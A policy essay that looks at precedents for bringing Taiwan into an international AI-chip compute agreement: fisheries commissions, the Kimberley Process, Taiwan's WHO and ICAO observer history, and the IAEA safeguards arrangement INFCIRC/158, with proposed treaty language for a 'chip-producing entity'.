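The Atlantic commission, ICCAT, also has a link to the FAO, whose director-general is the depositary of ICCAT's convention. The 2019 protocol avoids the FAO by having Taiwan deliver its instrument to the commission's executive secretary. It allows this only for the one fishing entity that had "cooperating" status by 10 July 2013, which identifies Taiwan without naming it. The annex with these terms was one of the last two issues the negotiators had to settle, according to a 2018 ICCAT record.

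Seven years after its adoption, the protocol is still not in force. ICCAT (2026) counts 56 parties to its convention, and three-quarters of them, or 42, must accept the protocol. ICCAT's latest list shows seven acceptances, most recently Panama's in December 2025, and three new parties that count as having accepted. The delay may have little to do with Taiwan, because the protocol also covers sharks and dispute settlement. Still, the delay is a good reason to put Taiwan's clause in a compute agreement's founding text rather than add it later by amendment.

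### The quota cut of 2006

The Atlantic commission has shown how severely other governments can treat Taiwan under these arrangements. In 2004 it formally identified Taiwan as a violator over excessive catches of bigeye tuna and "laundering", which generally means disguising where a catch came from or which ship made it. A year later, ICCAT (2005) found that Taiwan had done too little about either and imposed a special regime for 2006:

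- Taiwan could catch only 4,600 tonnes of Atlantic bigeye. Of this, 1,300 tonnes were for 60 ships that fished mainly for albacore, another tuna. The other 3,300 tonnes were for 15 ships that targeted bigeye, at 220 tonnes each.
- Those 15 ships had to carry observers throughout, report their catch to Taipei every day, and call at Cape Town or Las Palmas every three months. There, Taiwanese and local officials would inspect them and send a report to the commission within a week.
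- Taiwan had to scrap 160 large ships by the end of the year, 40 more than it had already promised.
- If Taiwan neither met the conditions nor otherwise put things right, the commission would decide on trade restrictions.

Taiwan's head of deep-sea fisheries told American officials that the sanctions were too severe. The officials urged Taiwan to stay in the commission and comply, according to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop (*Iccat Sanctions and Fishing Boat Problems*, 2005). Japan proposed similar sanctions in the western Pacific that December, but Taiwan averted them, according to another cable (Scoop, *Taiwan Defends Its Pacific Tuna Quota*).

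Taiwan met the conditions, as ICCAT (2006) recorded with satisfaction. In November 2006 the commission restored Taiwan's quota to 14,900 tonnes, and American diplomats expected 34 ships to return to service (Scoop's *Taiwan Regains ICCAT Fishing Quota*, 2006). Some monitoring continued, but for 2007 Taiwan had to report its bigeye catch to the commission every six months instead of every three.

The tuna case is strong evidence that the authorities in Taipei can carry out intrusive obligations, even when that means losing a large part of an industry. It is weaker evidence that other governments could force them to do the same with chips. The threat of trade restrictions was credible because importers could do without Taiwanese tuna, but they could not do without Taiwanese chips for long. Withholding chipmaking equipment would be a more realistic threat, though it would eventually reduce the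 world's chip supply too. Taiwan also had no vote on the tuna sanctions, and Taipei would probably insist on a vote before exposing TSMC to anything comparable.

The southern bluefin commission offers a milder way to enforce a limit. Taiwan exceeded its 1,140-tonne limit by 158 tonnes in 2004, so its 2005 limit fell by the same amount, to 982 tonnes. A compute agreement with a yearly cap on output could deduct any excess from the following year's allowance.

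### The Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process is closer to what a compute agreement would do than fisheries commissions are, because it follows a product through international trade rather than counting what ships catch. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners designed it to stop armed groups from funding wars with rough diamonds, and it began operating in 2003. Every cross-border shipment needs a certificate from the exporting country. American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) require the certificate to identify the exporter and importer and state the weight, value and number of parcels. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another.

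Under the founding document, Kimberley Process' *Kimberly Process certification* (2017), only states and regional economic organisations can be participants. Without an exception, participants would have had to stop trading rough diamonds with Taiwan, so they added one in a note. Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) names 60 participants, including China, and notes below the list that "the rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" has also met the minimum requirements. The list published by the Kimberley Process (2006) already included this note.

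European and American laws go further than the note. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), as amended, counts any qualifying "WTO-member or separate customs territory" as a participant, and the American rules also include a "customs territory" among participants. European and American customs officers can therefore accept Taiwan's certificates under their own law, whatever the international text calls Taiwan.

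Beijing tolerates Taiwan's use of the certificates but objects to its presence at meetings. In May 2017 its foreign ministry said that a 2003 understanding let Taiwan apply the certificate system "temporarily" but not attend working groups, even as an observer (CCAS's *China-Australia*, 2017). Other accounts contradict this. The trade publication Indian Jeweller reported that a plenary meeting in Brussels had made Taiwan an observer, after years in which its officials could attend only as members of an industry body. Reuters' *China, Taiwan spar over attendance at conflict diamond meeting* (2017) dates that decision to 2007.

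At a meeting in Australia that month, Chinese delegates reportedly shouted over the welcome ceremony until the organisers suspended proceedings. The chair then withdrew Taiwan's invitation after objections from China and several other delegations.

Taipei could issue similar certificates for AI chips, and other governments could recognise them under their customs laws. This would need very little agreement about Taiwan's status. But a certificate shows only what the exporting authorities declare, so inspectors would still have to check it against the fab's production. Excluding Taiwan's experts would also do more harm than it did in the diamond trade, where Taiwan has a minor role, because the working groups of a compute agreement would need engineers who know TSMC's processes.

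### A clause for a "chip-producing entity"

A compute agreement could adapt the fisheries formula in three sentences:

> A chip-producing entity is an authority, other than a state, that controls both access to plants that make AI chips and the export of those chips. It may agree to be bound by this agreement by delivering a written instrument to the secretariat, and shall then have the rights and duties of a party, with the necessary changes. This article applies only for the purposes of this agreement.

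Taiwan's name would appear only in a separate arrangement that the founding conference's chairman signs. The drafters could copy the Pacific conventions' provisions for arbitration at either side's request, for absent members and for a say in who runs the secretariat. The last would matter a great deal to Taipei, because the secretariat would presumably hire and direct the inspectors.

The clause would cover chip production but not necessarily computing. If the agreement also limited which models a data centre may train, it would need another sentence extending those limits to data centres the entity regulates.

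The United States could probably accept the clause, since it is the depositary of the Antigua Convention, which contains a similar one. The Netherlands and Japan would have to treat the entity as a party when they license exports of chipmaking equipment, or TSMC could lose its suppliers. Taiwan's legislature would probably have to approve the instrument, as it did for the North Pacific fisheries commission. Some legislators would object to the name "Chinese Taipei", but Taiwan already uses it in the fisheries commissions.

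Beijing would be the hardest to persuade. The PRC already takes part in fisheries commissions that use the term "fishing entity", which was also meant for Taiwan, so a category that only Taiwan would qualify for is less of a problem than it might seem. But Beijing gave up little by accepting that term. The title of a study by two analysts at a US congressional commission, Hsu and Southerland's *Taiwan's Global Fisheries Modestly Advance its "International Space"*, describes Taiwan's diplomatic gains as modest. A seat in a body that regulates AI chips would be worth much more to Taipei.

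Beijing would probably object most to giving Taiwan a veto. If the body decided everything by consensus, as Scher and colleagues propose, giving Taiwan a party's full rights would let it block decisions about data centres in China. One possible compromise is the arrangement in the western and central Pacific fisheries commission, where Taiwan can block the division of the catch but not ordinary decisions. A compute agreement could similarly require Taiwan's consent only for output caps and inspection rules that apply to its own fabs.

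## Attending as an observer: the World Health Assembly and ICAO

An organisation can also let Taiwan attend its meetings as an observer or a guest, without the duties a fishing entity has or the say in decisions it usually gets. Two UN agencies have done this. The World Health Organization (WHO) let Taiwan observe its yearly assembly from 2009 to 2016, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, let it attend one assembly in 2013. Both then stopped inviting it, although their rules had not changed.

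### Members, observers and guests

WHO's members set its policy at the World Health Assembly (WHA). An observer there can speak in debates, attend side meetings and lobby the members, but cannot vote. Herington and Lee (2014), in *The limits of global health diplomacy*, distinguish three kinds of observer. The Holy See attends as a non-member state. Palestinian representatives attend under a resolution of the Assembly. Others, such as the Red Cross federation and the Order of Malta, need an invitation from WHO's Director-General each year, and Taiwan was in this group. WHO's constitution does not provide for observers (Talmon 2020, *Germany supports Taiwan’s participation in the WHA as an observer*), so a would-be observer that isn't invited has no treaty right to attend.

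Taiwan had even less standing at ICAO, where its officials attended in 2013 as guests of the council's president, for that meeting only. ICAO's rules let its council or assembly invite non-member states as observers, but Chen thinks Taiwan is unlikely to qualify because the rule seems to require statehood.

### Eight years at the World Health Assembly

From 1997, governments that recognised Taiwan regularly proposed that the WHA invite it as an observer, and the members refused. Taipei tried less and less controversial names, including "Taiwan, health entity", without success. Beijing offered Taiwanese officials places on its own delegation, but Taipei would not accept them.

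On 14 May 2005 WHO's Secretariat signed a memorandum of understanding with Beijing about technical contacts with Taiwan. Neither side has published it, but a WHO document on how to implement it is public. According to Herington and Lee, Taiwanese experts could attend WHO's technical meetings only in a personal capacity and with the approval of China's health ministry, and WHO agreed not to invite any Taiwanese official of director-general rank or above. Taiwan's Presidential Office says experts also had to apply five weeks in advance. One provision helped Taiwan by allowing for WHO to send experts there in a serious outbreak if necessary. The Taipei Times reported this provision, citing a KMT official who had obtained the memorandum's contents from Beijing.

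Relations with Beijing improved after the KMT's Ma Ying-jeou became president in 2008. In January 2009 WHO accepted Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control as a contact point under the International Health Regulations, the rules for reporting outbreaks that could cross borders. On 28 April WHO faxed an invitation to "the Department of Health, Chinese Taipei", and the health minister went to Geneva that May. Similar invitations followed every year until 2016.

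Ma's government played down Beijing's part in this. The health minister at the time attributed the first invitation to "direct communications" with WHO. That account became hard to defend in May 2011, when an opposition legislator released an internal WHO memo. Anne Marie Worning, executive director of the Director-General's office, had issued it on 14 September 2010. The Taipei Times (2011) confirmed with WHO that the memo was genuine.

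The memo told staff that the correct term was "the Taiwan Province of China" and that they should list information about Taiwan under China. It also explained that WHO could deal with Taiwan's health authorities under an arrangement that China's mission had communicated to the Director-General. Taipei sent a formal protest, which the Taipei Times (2011) printed, but its delegation still attended that year's assembly as "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan had secured an acceptable name for its delegates but had no control over what WHO's staff called it elsewhere. The founders of a compute agreement would need to settle both what Taiwan's delegates are called and what the organization's staff call Taiwan in other contexts.

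Taiwan's last invitation to the World Health Assembly was for May 2016, the month the DPP's Tsai Ing-wen took office. The invitation, which Talmon quotes, cited Resolution 2758 and was "in line with the One-China principle as reflected therein".

### A guest in Montreal

The United States wanted ICAO to admit Taiwan as an observer in 2013. China objected and proposed that Taiwan attend as a "guest" instead. The council's president, Roberto Kobeh González, told Taiwanese reporters that he had invited Taiwan "at the suggestion of the government of China", according to the Taipei Times (2013). Taiwan's aviation officials wore badges reading "Guest" at the assembly, Taiwan's first in 42 years.

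Ma's foreign minister assured legislators that this was a compromise and would not become the model for other organisations. Lin Chia-lung, then an opposition legislator and now foreign minister, thought the president was telling the world with his remark that invitations for Taiwan had to go through China.

He was right about ICAO, which held its next assembly, in 2016, without Taiwan. ICAO's head of communications explained that although the agency had made arrangements for Taiwan in 2013, "there are no such arrangements for this one". ICAO also refused to accredit Taiwanese journalists. CPJ's *Taiwanese journalists barred from UN aviation agency assembly* reports that ICAO had at first turned them away in 2013 too, and reversed that decision only after China asked it to invite Taiwan.

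### Two explanations for the reversal

Beijing says Taiwan had attended under special arrangements that depended on a shared understanding of one China, known as the "1992 consensus" (unrelated to the GATT compromise of the same year). Under this formula, both sides accept that there is one China but interpret this differently. The KMT endorses it and the DPP does not. A Chinese spokesman said in 2016 that earlier arrangements at ICAO had come from a "consensus" between Beijing and Taipei, according to Gulf Times' *Angry Taiwan blames China for ICAO exclusion*. Another spokesman made the same argument about the WHA, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

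Taipei and its supporters answer that Beijing is using technical bodies to pressure Taiwan politically. Chen (2020), in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, observes that WHO's rules were the same before and after 2016, and that neither Chinese nor WHO officials had claimed that Taiwan's attendance broke them. She argues that only Beijing's attitude changed, after Taiwan's voters chose a president it disliked.

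Both explanations imply that Taiwan attended when Beijing agreed and stayed out when it did not. WHO officials said much the same. In 2009 one of them called the first invitation a reflection of the improved relationship, and added that "maybe we can expect this to continue" as long as the relationship did (Taipei Times). In 2019 a spokesman said that WHO had issued the earlier invitations on the basis of a "cross-strait understanding" and would not issue one without it (Taipei Times (2019)). Taipei rejected that description when WHO first gave it in 2017, but the 2010 memo and the events at ICAO support it. The main disagreement is over whether the two agencies should have given Beijing this power.

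In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States, Germany and six other governments asked Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus to invite Taiwan to the Assembly. WHO's principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, replied that a Director-General could issue invitations only with clear support from the members, and that the members had "divergent views" (KFF). Chen finds no such requirement in WHO's constitution or the Assembly's rules, and notes that the previous Director-General had never referred the question to the Assembly.

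Talmon takes WHO's side and goes further. Under WHO's constitution, the Assembly may invite a national organisation only with the consent of "the Government concerned", and he argues that this must apply even more strongly to part of a state's territory. His argument works only if Taiwan is part of the PRC's territory, which Taipei denies. Chen seems to have the better reading of the Director-General's powers. But even if Chen is right, Taiwan might not gain much, because a Director-General who invited it over Beijing's objection would defy members who have voted down the idea year after year.

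Supporters also argue that excluding Taiwan leaves too large a gap in global health coverage. Talmon points out that WHO has had much larger gaps. Until the early 1970s it had no representatives from mainland China, which had at least 550 million people, and West Germany worked behind the scenes for more than 20 years to keep East Germany out. Governments have repeatedly accepted poorer health coverage to protect their positions on which states to recognize, so negotiators should not assume that the technical case for counting Taiwan's chips will be enough.

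### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

The WHA excluded Taiwan for the tenth year in a row on 18 May 2026. In the debate's fixed format, two governments speak for the proposal to include Taiwan and two speak against it. This time Palau and Paraguay spoke for it and China and Pakistan against, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*. The Assembly's president then left the item off the agenda. China's delegate ruled out Taiwan's participation "in any form" (To Vima).

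A Taiwanese magazine obtained what appear to be internal Chinese diplomatic papers. If they are genuine, Beijing prepares for these debates by lining up friendly governments, and was doing so weeks before the 2026 assembly (胡 2026, *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」*). Nobody seems to have authenticated them. But the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026) publicly mentions governments that had written to the Director-General in support of Beijing.

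ICAO's most recent assembly ran from 23 September to 3 October 2025. Taipei asked to attend as a guest again, and the leaders of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) urged the council's president to invite it. Taiwan's officials ended up campaigning outside the meeting in Canada (Taiwan Today, *Taiwan calls for ICAO participation from sidelines of 42nd assembly*, 2025). The assembly normally meets every three years, so Taiwan's next chance will probably come in 2028.

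### What exclusion costs

The most serious evidence comes from the 2003 SARS outbreak, in which Taiwan had 680 cases and 81 deaths. Herington and Lee write that Taipei tried to notify WHO directly in April, but official notifications were delayed and direct assistance was blocked. Their source is a newspaper article by Eugene Chien, Taiwan's foreign minister at the time. Taiwanese participants they interviewed recalled that the island had coped relatively well and that health officials had found WHO's expertise useful but not essential.

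Taiwanese representatives attended only 21 of about 1,000 WHO technical meetings between 2005 and 2008, though this comparison exaggerates the problem because Taiwan would not have wanted to attend them all. The 2011 figures are a better measure because they count only the activities Taiwan asked to join. WHO approved eight of its 21 applications that year, even though Taiwan was an observer and had good relations with Beijing. Late approval can be as bad as refusal. Taipei once received its invitation to a flu vaccine meeting in Beijing on the day of the meeting (Taiwan News).

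WHO responds that technical contacts continue whether or not Taiwan attends the Assembly. WHO's *Information sharing on COVID-19* (2020) states that Taiwan's contact point receives communications under the health regulations and can use WHO's password-protected site for news of outbreaks. Two Taiwanese experts also joined a WHO research forum in February 2020. Beijing calls the flow of information "unimpeded" and says it approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO activities in the year to May 2026, but does not say how many it refused. For the year before, it claimed to have approved all 11 applications, covering 12 people.

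Taiwan has kept its WHO contact point since the invitations stopped, but it does not work as well as a member's. In its *WMA Council Resolution on Observer Status for Taiwan*, the World Medical Association complains that WHO slows the exchange of information by leaving Taiwan's contact details off the portal where other governments would look for them.

Taiwan's air traffic controllers handled 1.64 million flights in 2024 (Taipei Times), so pilots from many countries depend on Taiwan knowing ICAO's current standards. In 2013 the head of Taiwan's aviation authority said it had trouble getting safety information from ICAO. An ICAO consultant had just told reporters that Taiwan's flight data should reach ICAO through China. The aviation head denied that Taipei had ever asked China to forward the data, and said her agency published it on its website. Taiwan therefore has to find out by other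 means what ICAO members receive automatically, though none of this shows that its exclusion has caused an accident.

### Observer status in a compute agreement

Inspectors could not rely on access of this kind. If it lapsed for a year, they could not make up for it with a thorough visit later, because the chips they should have counted would already have left the plant. At TSMC's target rate for advanced packaging, as many as 1.5 million wafers could go uncounted in that year.

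The five-week rule would be a problem even in a good year. The draft agreement requires 14 days' notice of a shipment. If an inspector had a question about the shipment and needed Beijing's permission to consult a Taiwanese engineer, the chips could leave three weeks before the answer came.

An observer also has no duties, so Taipei would not have to report production or admit inspectors to its fabs. It could also stop cooperating if Beijing had it removed from the meetings. Beijing would then have to weigh its wish to punish a Taiwanese government against its interest in having the chips counted. That interest might restrain Beijing more than concern for public health has, but an inspection system should not depend on the result of each Taiwanese election.

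Observer status would be more useful for letting Taiwan give its views. Delegates deciding how to convert wafer counts into chip counts, or what inspectors may photograph in a clean room, would want to hear from officials who regulate TSMC. An observer can speak on such questions but not vote, and Beijing has accepted Taiwan as an observer before.

The founders could make the seat harder to take away by granting it permanently in the agreement or in a resolution, as the WHA did for the Palestinians. If the body decided by consensus, one objection would stop a yearly invitation, whereas removing a permanent observer would require every member to agree. The founders should also bar the secretariat from making unpublished agreements with one member about another participant's access. WHO's members never voted on the 2005 memorandum, and Taipei had to learn its terms from a party official and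 a leak.

A compute agreement should keep its arrangements for inspections separate from Taiwan's observer seat. Taiwan kept its contact point at WHO after losing its place at the Assembly because the contact point had a separate basis in the International Health Regulations. A compute agreement could likewise put production reports and access to fabs in a standing arrangement that continues whether or not Taiwan's officials attend meetings.

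## Nuclear inspections in Taiwan under a three-party agreement

Taiwan lost its place at the World Health Assembly when its relations with Beijing broke down, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities regardless of who was in office. The inspections depend mainly on an agreement that the IAEA, the United States and the Republic of China signed in December 1971, three days before the agency excluded Taipei's representatives. Scher and colleagues suggest copying these inspections for AI chips.

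### Three agreements

In 1955 the United States agreed to supply Taiwan with civilian nuclear technology, on condition that Taiwan used it only for peaceful purposes and let American officials check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later developed its own "safeguards", the accounting, inspection and surveillance it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The United States then handed the checking over to the IAEA. Lawyers usually cite the agreements that followed by the number of the IAEA information circular ("INFCIRC") containing the text.

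| Agreement | Date | Parties | Covers | If the IAEA cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/72 | Signed 21 September 1964 | IAEA, United States, ROC | American supplies | (INFCIRC/158 replaced it) |
| INFCIRC/133 | In force 13 October 1969 | IAEA, ROC | A research reactor from Canada, with its fuel and heavy water | Nobody else has a right to |
| INFCIRC/158 | Signed and in force 6 December 1971 | IAEA, United States, ROC | American supplies, and nuclear material made or processed with them | American inspection rights revive |

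Taiwan's regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, confuses the first of these agreements with the last. Its web page *IAEA*, updated in December 2025, dates INFCIRC/158 to 1964. According to the copy of the agreement on the regulator's website, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the two governments' request on 23 February 1971. The Canadian reactor has a separate agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969). The United States is not a party to it.

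The three parties signed the agreement in Vienna on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). On 9 December the IAEA's Board adopted a similar resolution on China, and the agency began to wind up its technical aid and research support in Taiwan, according to its *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1972). The parties had held an approved text for nine months and presumably knew that the Board was about to vote. If they had waited another week, they would probably have been unable to sign.

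### How the agreement works

INFCIRC/158 uses two lists, called inventories, one for each government. Taiwan's inventory includes reactors and nuclear material from the United States, and any plutonium that Taiwan produces with them. It also includes any other facility while it holds listed material. Under Section 2, the ROC promises not to use anything on its inventory "to further any military purpose", which would rule out a submarine reactor as well as a bomb. Section 3 places a similar duty on the United States for plutonium and enriched uranium that Taiwan sends to it.

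Section 9 requires the two governments to notify the IAEA jointly of each transfer from the United States to Taiwan. They normally have two weeks after the shipment arrives to report its composition, quantity, sender and recipient, so Taiwan could not hide an American shipment without Washington's help. The IAEA then has 30 days to confirm that it has listed the items or explain that it cannot safeguard them. Taiwan alone reports the plutonium its reactors make, but the IAEA may check the calculation, and the IAEA's figure applies until the parties agree on another.

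The United States kept its right under the 1955 agreement to inspect what it had supplied, but Section 6 suspends that right for any item while it is on Taiwan's inventory. If the Board finds that the IAEA can no longer ensure that an item is in peaceful use, Section 7 automatically removes it from the inventory, and the American right to inspect it resumes without new negotiation. The IAEA may also give the United States what it knows about the item. This fallback depends on a Board finding, so if inspectors stopped coming and the Board did nothing, the items would stay on the inventory and the American right would stay suspended.

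Section 23 deals with cheating. The Board first calls on the government concerned to correct the violation. If the government does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board may use the penalties in the IAEA's statute, which include cutting off assistance, demanding the return of supplied material and reporting the case to the UN Security Council. It may also release the IAEA from its duty to inspect, which makes sense as a penalty because, under Section 7, it would bring back American inspectors.

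Under Section 25, Taipei must give inspectors the relevant protections in the IAEA's standard agreement on privileges and immunities, such as immunity from arrest. Because this duty is in the safeguards agreement itself, it did not lapse when Taipei lost its place in the agency. Taipei also kept, at least formally, the right to take a dispute to binding arbitration.

INFCIRC/158 lasts as long as the US–Taiwan nuclear agreement on which it is based, though any party can end it earlier on six months' notice. Section 1(c) defines the underlying agreement as the one of 1955 "or a new superseding agreement for cooperation". Washington and Taipei could therefore replace the 1955 agreement and keep INFCIRC/158 in force without asking the IAEA's Board to approve anything.

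### Keeping the inspections going in 1972

Romania had proposed the Board's resolution of December 1971, and its diplomats closely followed what happened next. Their reports were often second-hand, and their government sympathised with Beijing, but American documents support the main points.

The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported on 15 March that the IAEA had delayed publishing INFCIRC/158 until after a Board meeting on 29 February, so that the Board would not discuss inspections in Taiwan. The IAEA's lawyers held that agreements signed before the December resolution remained valid unless the Board decided otherwise. If no government objected to the published text, the Secretariat would take that as permission to carry on.

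A month later, Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, reported that the United States, Canada, and three IAEA officials wanted the inspections to continue. The officials were the American deputy director general, the chief inspector, and the Japanese head of the legal department, who said that ending the inspections would endanger Japan. The IAEA Secretariat planned to inspect "in a tacit manner" while keeping Beijing informed of the details. The director general, Sigvard Eklund, hoped to go to Beijing to discuss the matter.

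The inspection was postponed from April to May or June, and apparently did not take place until October. Summaries of further telegrams in the Digital Archive, a collection of diplomatic papers, indicate that Canada had asked for it. In November the Canadian embassy in Beijing told the Chinese foreign ministry that the inspections needed to continue.

Ecobescu (1972), Romania's deputy foreign minister, reported in *Control by the International Atomic Energy Agency in Taiwan* that the PRC favoured ending all contact between the IAEA and Taiwan. But the PRC had not taken up its place in the agency and did not intend to for the moment. Ecobescu advised his government to take no action over the inspections, but to tell Beijing about them and ask for its suggestions. The inspections continued through the year partly because their supporters avoided a vote and the PRC, which disliked them most,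 was not in the agency to demand one.

American officials expected this to be temporary. On 1 December 1972 Van Doren, a lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent a memorandum to Dwight Porter, who had signed INFCIRC/158 for Washington. In *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant*, Van Doren (1972) concluded that the Board would not approve any further agreement with Taipei. But INFCIRC/158 already covered a "superseding agreement", so the new nuclear agreement that Washington and Taipei had signed in April 1972 came under it automatically.

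Van Doren thought it "quite clear" that the PRC would insist on an end to the inspections if it joined the IAEA. American inspection rights would then revive, but the Canadian reactor would go uninspected because Canada had no inspection rights of its own. Canada had also stopped recognising Taipei, so it presumably could not negotiate any.

### Why the inspections outlasted Beijing's entry

The PRC joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, according to the agency, and the inspections continued. Beijing does not seem to have explained publicly why it accepted them, so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork.

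The legal position favoured keeping the existing arrangement. The PRC was not a party to INFCIRC/158, so it could not give notice to end it. It would have needed the Board to end it, against the wishes of the United States and probably of Japan and Canada. The PRC also could not offer to replace the agreement with one of its own, because its first safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force only in September 1989.

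A victory on the Board would also have been awkward for Beijing. If the IAEA's inspectors had been expelled, American inspectors would probably have returned under Sections 6 and 7, with legal rights of access to Taiwan's reactors and a stronger presence on the island than the IAEA's. If Beijing had somehow blocked both, nobody would have been monitoring a nuclear programme that had already caused alarm. Beijing had more reason than anyone to fear a Taiwanese bomb, and this seems the most convincing explanation, although no Chinese document confirms it.

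The IAEA also made the inspections easier to accept by changing how it described them. In a footnote to its list of safeguards protocols, it explains that, under a Board decision, its relations with the authorities in "Taiwan, China" are "non-governmental". This is hard to reconcile with INFCIRC/158, which assigns every duty on the Taiwanese side to the "Government of the Republic of China". The IAEA has never had to resolve the discrepancy, because it can apply the old agreement without signing a new one.

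### Taiwan's weapons programme

The inspections faced a serious test because some Taiwanese officials wanted a nuclear bomb for more than two decades. According to Defense One (2020), the PRC's first nuclear test, in 1964, prompted Taiwan's weapons effort. The physicist Ta-you Wu, an adviser to President Chiang Kai-shek, talked him out of the defence ministry's 1967 plan to produce plutonium for weapons. Taiwan then bought the Canadian research reactor, which was the same model as the one that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

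*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) collects and annotates the American documents that provide much of what is known about the next decade. In November 1972 the CIA judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but doubted that it would actually make and test one. The Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. To use the plutonium, Taiwan would have to separate it from spent fuel, a chemical process called reprocessing. Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) kept looking for foreign companies that would sell it the equipment.

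| Year | What came to light | Who found it | What Taiwan did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Signs of secret reprocessing work at INER | The IAEA's chief inspector and American diplomats | Promised to stop all activities related to reprocessing |
| 1977 | An exit from the Canadian reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover | Probably an IAEA inspector | Suspended the reactor and closed a plutonium laboratory |
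| 1978 | Suspected uranium enrichment at a military institute | An American team | Denied the work and renounced nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | A new facility for handling plutonium at INER | American officials | Dismantled it and shut the reactor for good |

The IAEA performed well in the 1970s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits it with a vital role in discovering the secret work, when Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities. The agency added cameras at the reactor, examined spent fuel and checked Taiwan's declarations closely. But the exit from the fuel pond was a bad lapse, because someone could have removed fuel through it without the IAEA knowing. The inspectors blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation more than any flaw in the safeguards, and they had found no sign of missing fuel when the exit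 was discovered.

The record from the late 1980s is less encouraging. Taiwan again tried to build a secret facility for separating plutonium, and the CIA, which had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear establishment, seems to have detected it before the IAEA did. In January 1988 INER's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family while on holiday, and soon afterwards American officials visited INER and found the facility. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, but Defense One estimates that it was one to two years from having a weapon. Part of this record is still classified, so the IAEA may have contributed more than is publicly known.

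The United States also handled enforcement. In March 1977 the State Department instructed its ambassador to demand that Taiwan suspend the reactor, end work leading to weapons-usable material, and send its plutonium to the United States. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave way in April. In 1978, as president, he complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But he could hardly refuse the demands, because Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and for reactor fuel. Burr adds that an authoritarian government could make such concessions without regard to public opinion. Taiwan's elected governments would find it much harder to accept such secret demands.

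The IAEA's Board does not seem to have used Section 23 in any of these cases. One reason may be that a formal finding against Taiwan would have opened the debate that supporters of inspections had avoided since 1972. In November of that year, American diplomats in Vienna warned in a cable that both of Taiwan's safeguards agreements would be vulnerable if the PRC pushed the Board to cancel them. The diplomats hoped that West German involvement in Taiwan's nuclear programme would add a vote for keeping the agreements. The IAEA could find evidence of cheating in Taiwan, but it was safer to leave the response to Washington.

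### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the gap in coverage

Taiwan's weapons work also exposed a gap in INFCIRC/158, which covered what the United States had supplied but not everything nuclear in Taiwan. Van Doren had seen the problem in 1972, when a German company wanted to sell Taiwan parts for a reprocessing plant. Unless the plant included American equipment, the agreement would cover it only while it held material of American origin.

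The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would normally have closed the gap, because it requires members without nuclear weapons to accept "full-scope" IAEA safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. The ROC ratified the treaty on 27 January 1970 but had not concluded the required safeguards agreement when it lost China's seat, and the Board would not approve one afterwards.

Governments also disagree about whether Taiwan is bound by the NPT. In September 1972 Beijing told the UN that everything Taipei had signed or ratified for China since 1 October 1949 was "illegal and null and void", as quoted in the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977). When Beijing joined the NPT, it again called Taipei's ratification illegal. Taipei says it will keep to the treaty's terms, and the United States regards it as bound by them, according to papers that the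 White House sent to Congress in January 2014. According to the same papers, however, Taipei had no apparent legal obligation to accept full-scope safeguards apart from its own view of its duties under the NPT.

Washington and Taipei get round this by treating all nuclear material, equipment and facilities in Taiwan as if the United States had supplied them. Everything therefore goes on the inventory, and the IAEA can inspect it under INFCIRC/158. In March 1977, the State Department had already demanded that every present and future facility come under the US–Taiwan nuclear agreement.

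The fiction also lets other governments trade with Taiwan. A country that may export nuclear items only under safeguards cannot easily sign a safeguards agreement with Taipei, but it can add its exports to the American inventory. West German diplomats raised this option with Washington in 1980. The White House papers list supply arrangements involving Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In return, Washington gained a say in Taiwan's nuclear dealings with all of them. For the German exports, Washington insisted that it and Taipei both approve each addition to the inventory, and that Taiwan's promises to the United States also cover the German items.

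### Wider access by letter

Full-scope safeguards still depend heavily on what a government declares. In the 1990s the IAEA drew up a model "Additional Protocol", under which governments provide much more information and inspectors can visit places beyond the declared sites. Such access might have revealed the secret facility at INER earlier.

A state normally adopts the protocol by signing it with the IAEA after the Board has approved it, but Taiwan could not do that. Instead, on 25 March 1998, Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, wrote to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council and proposed applying the protocol's measures in Taiwan. The chairman accepted by letter on 26 June. According to the White House papers, Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first anywhere to come under the measures.

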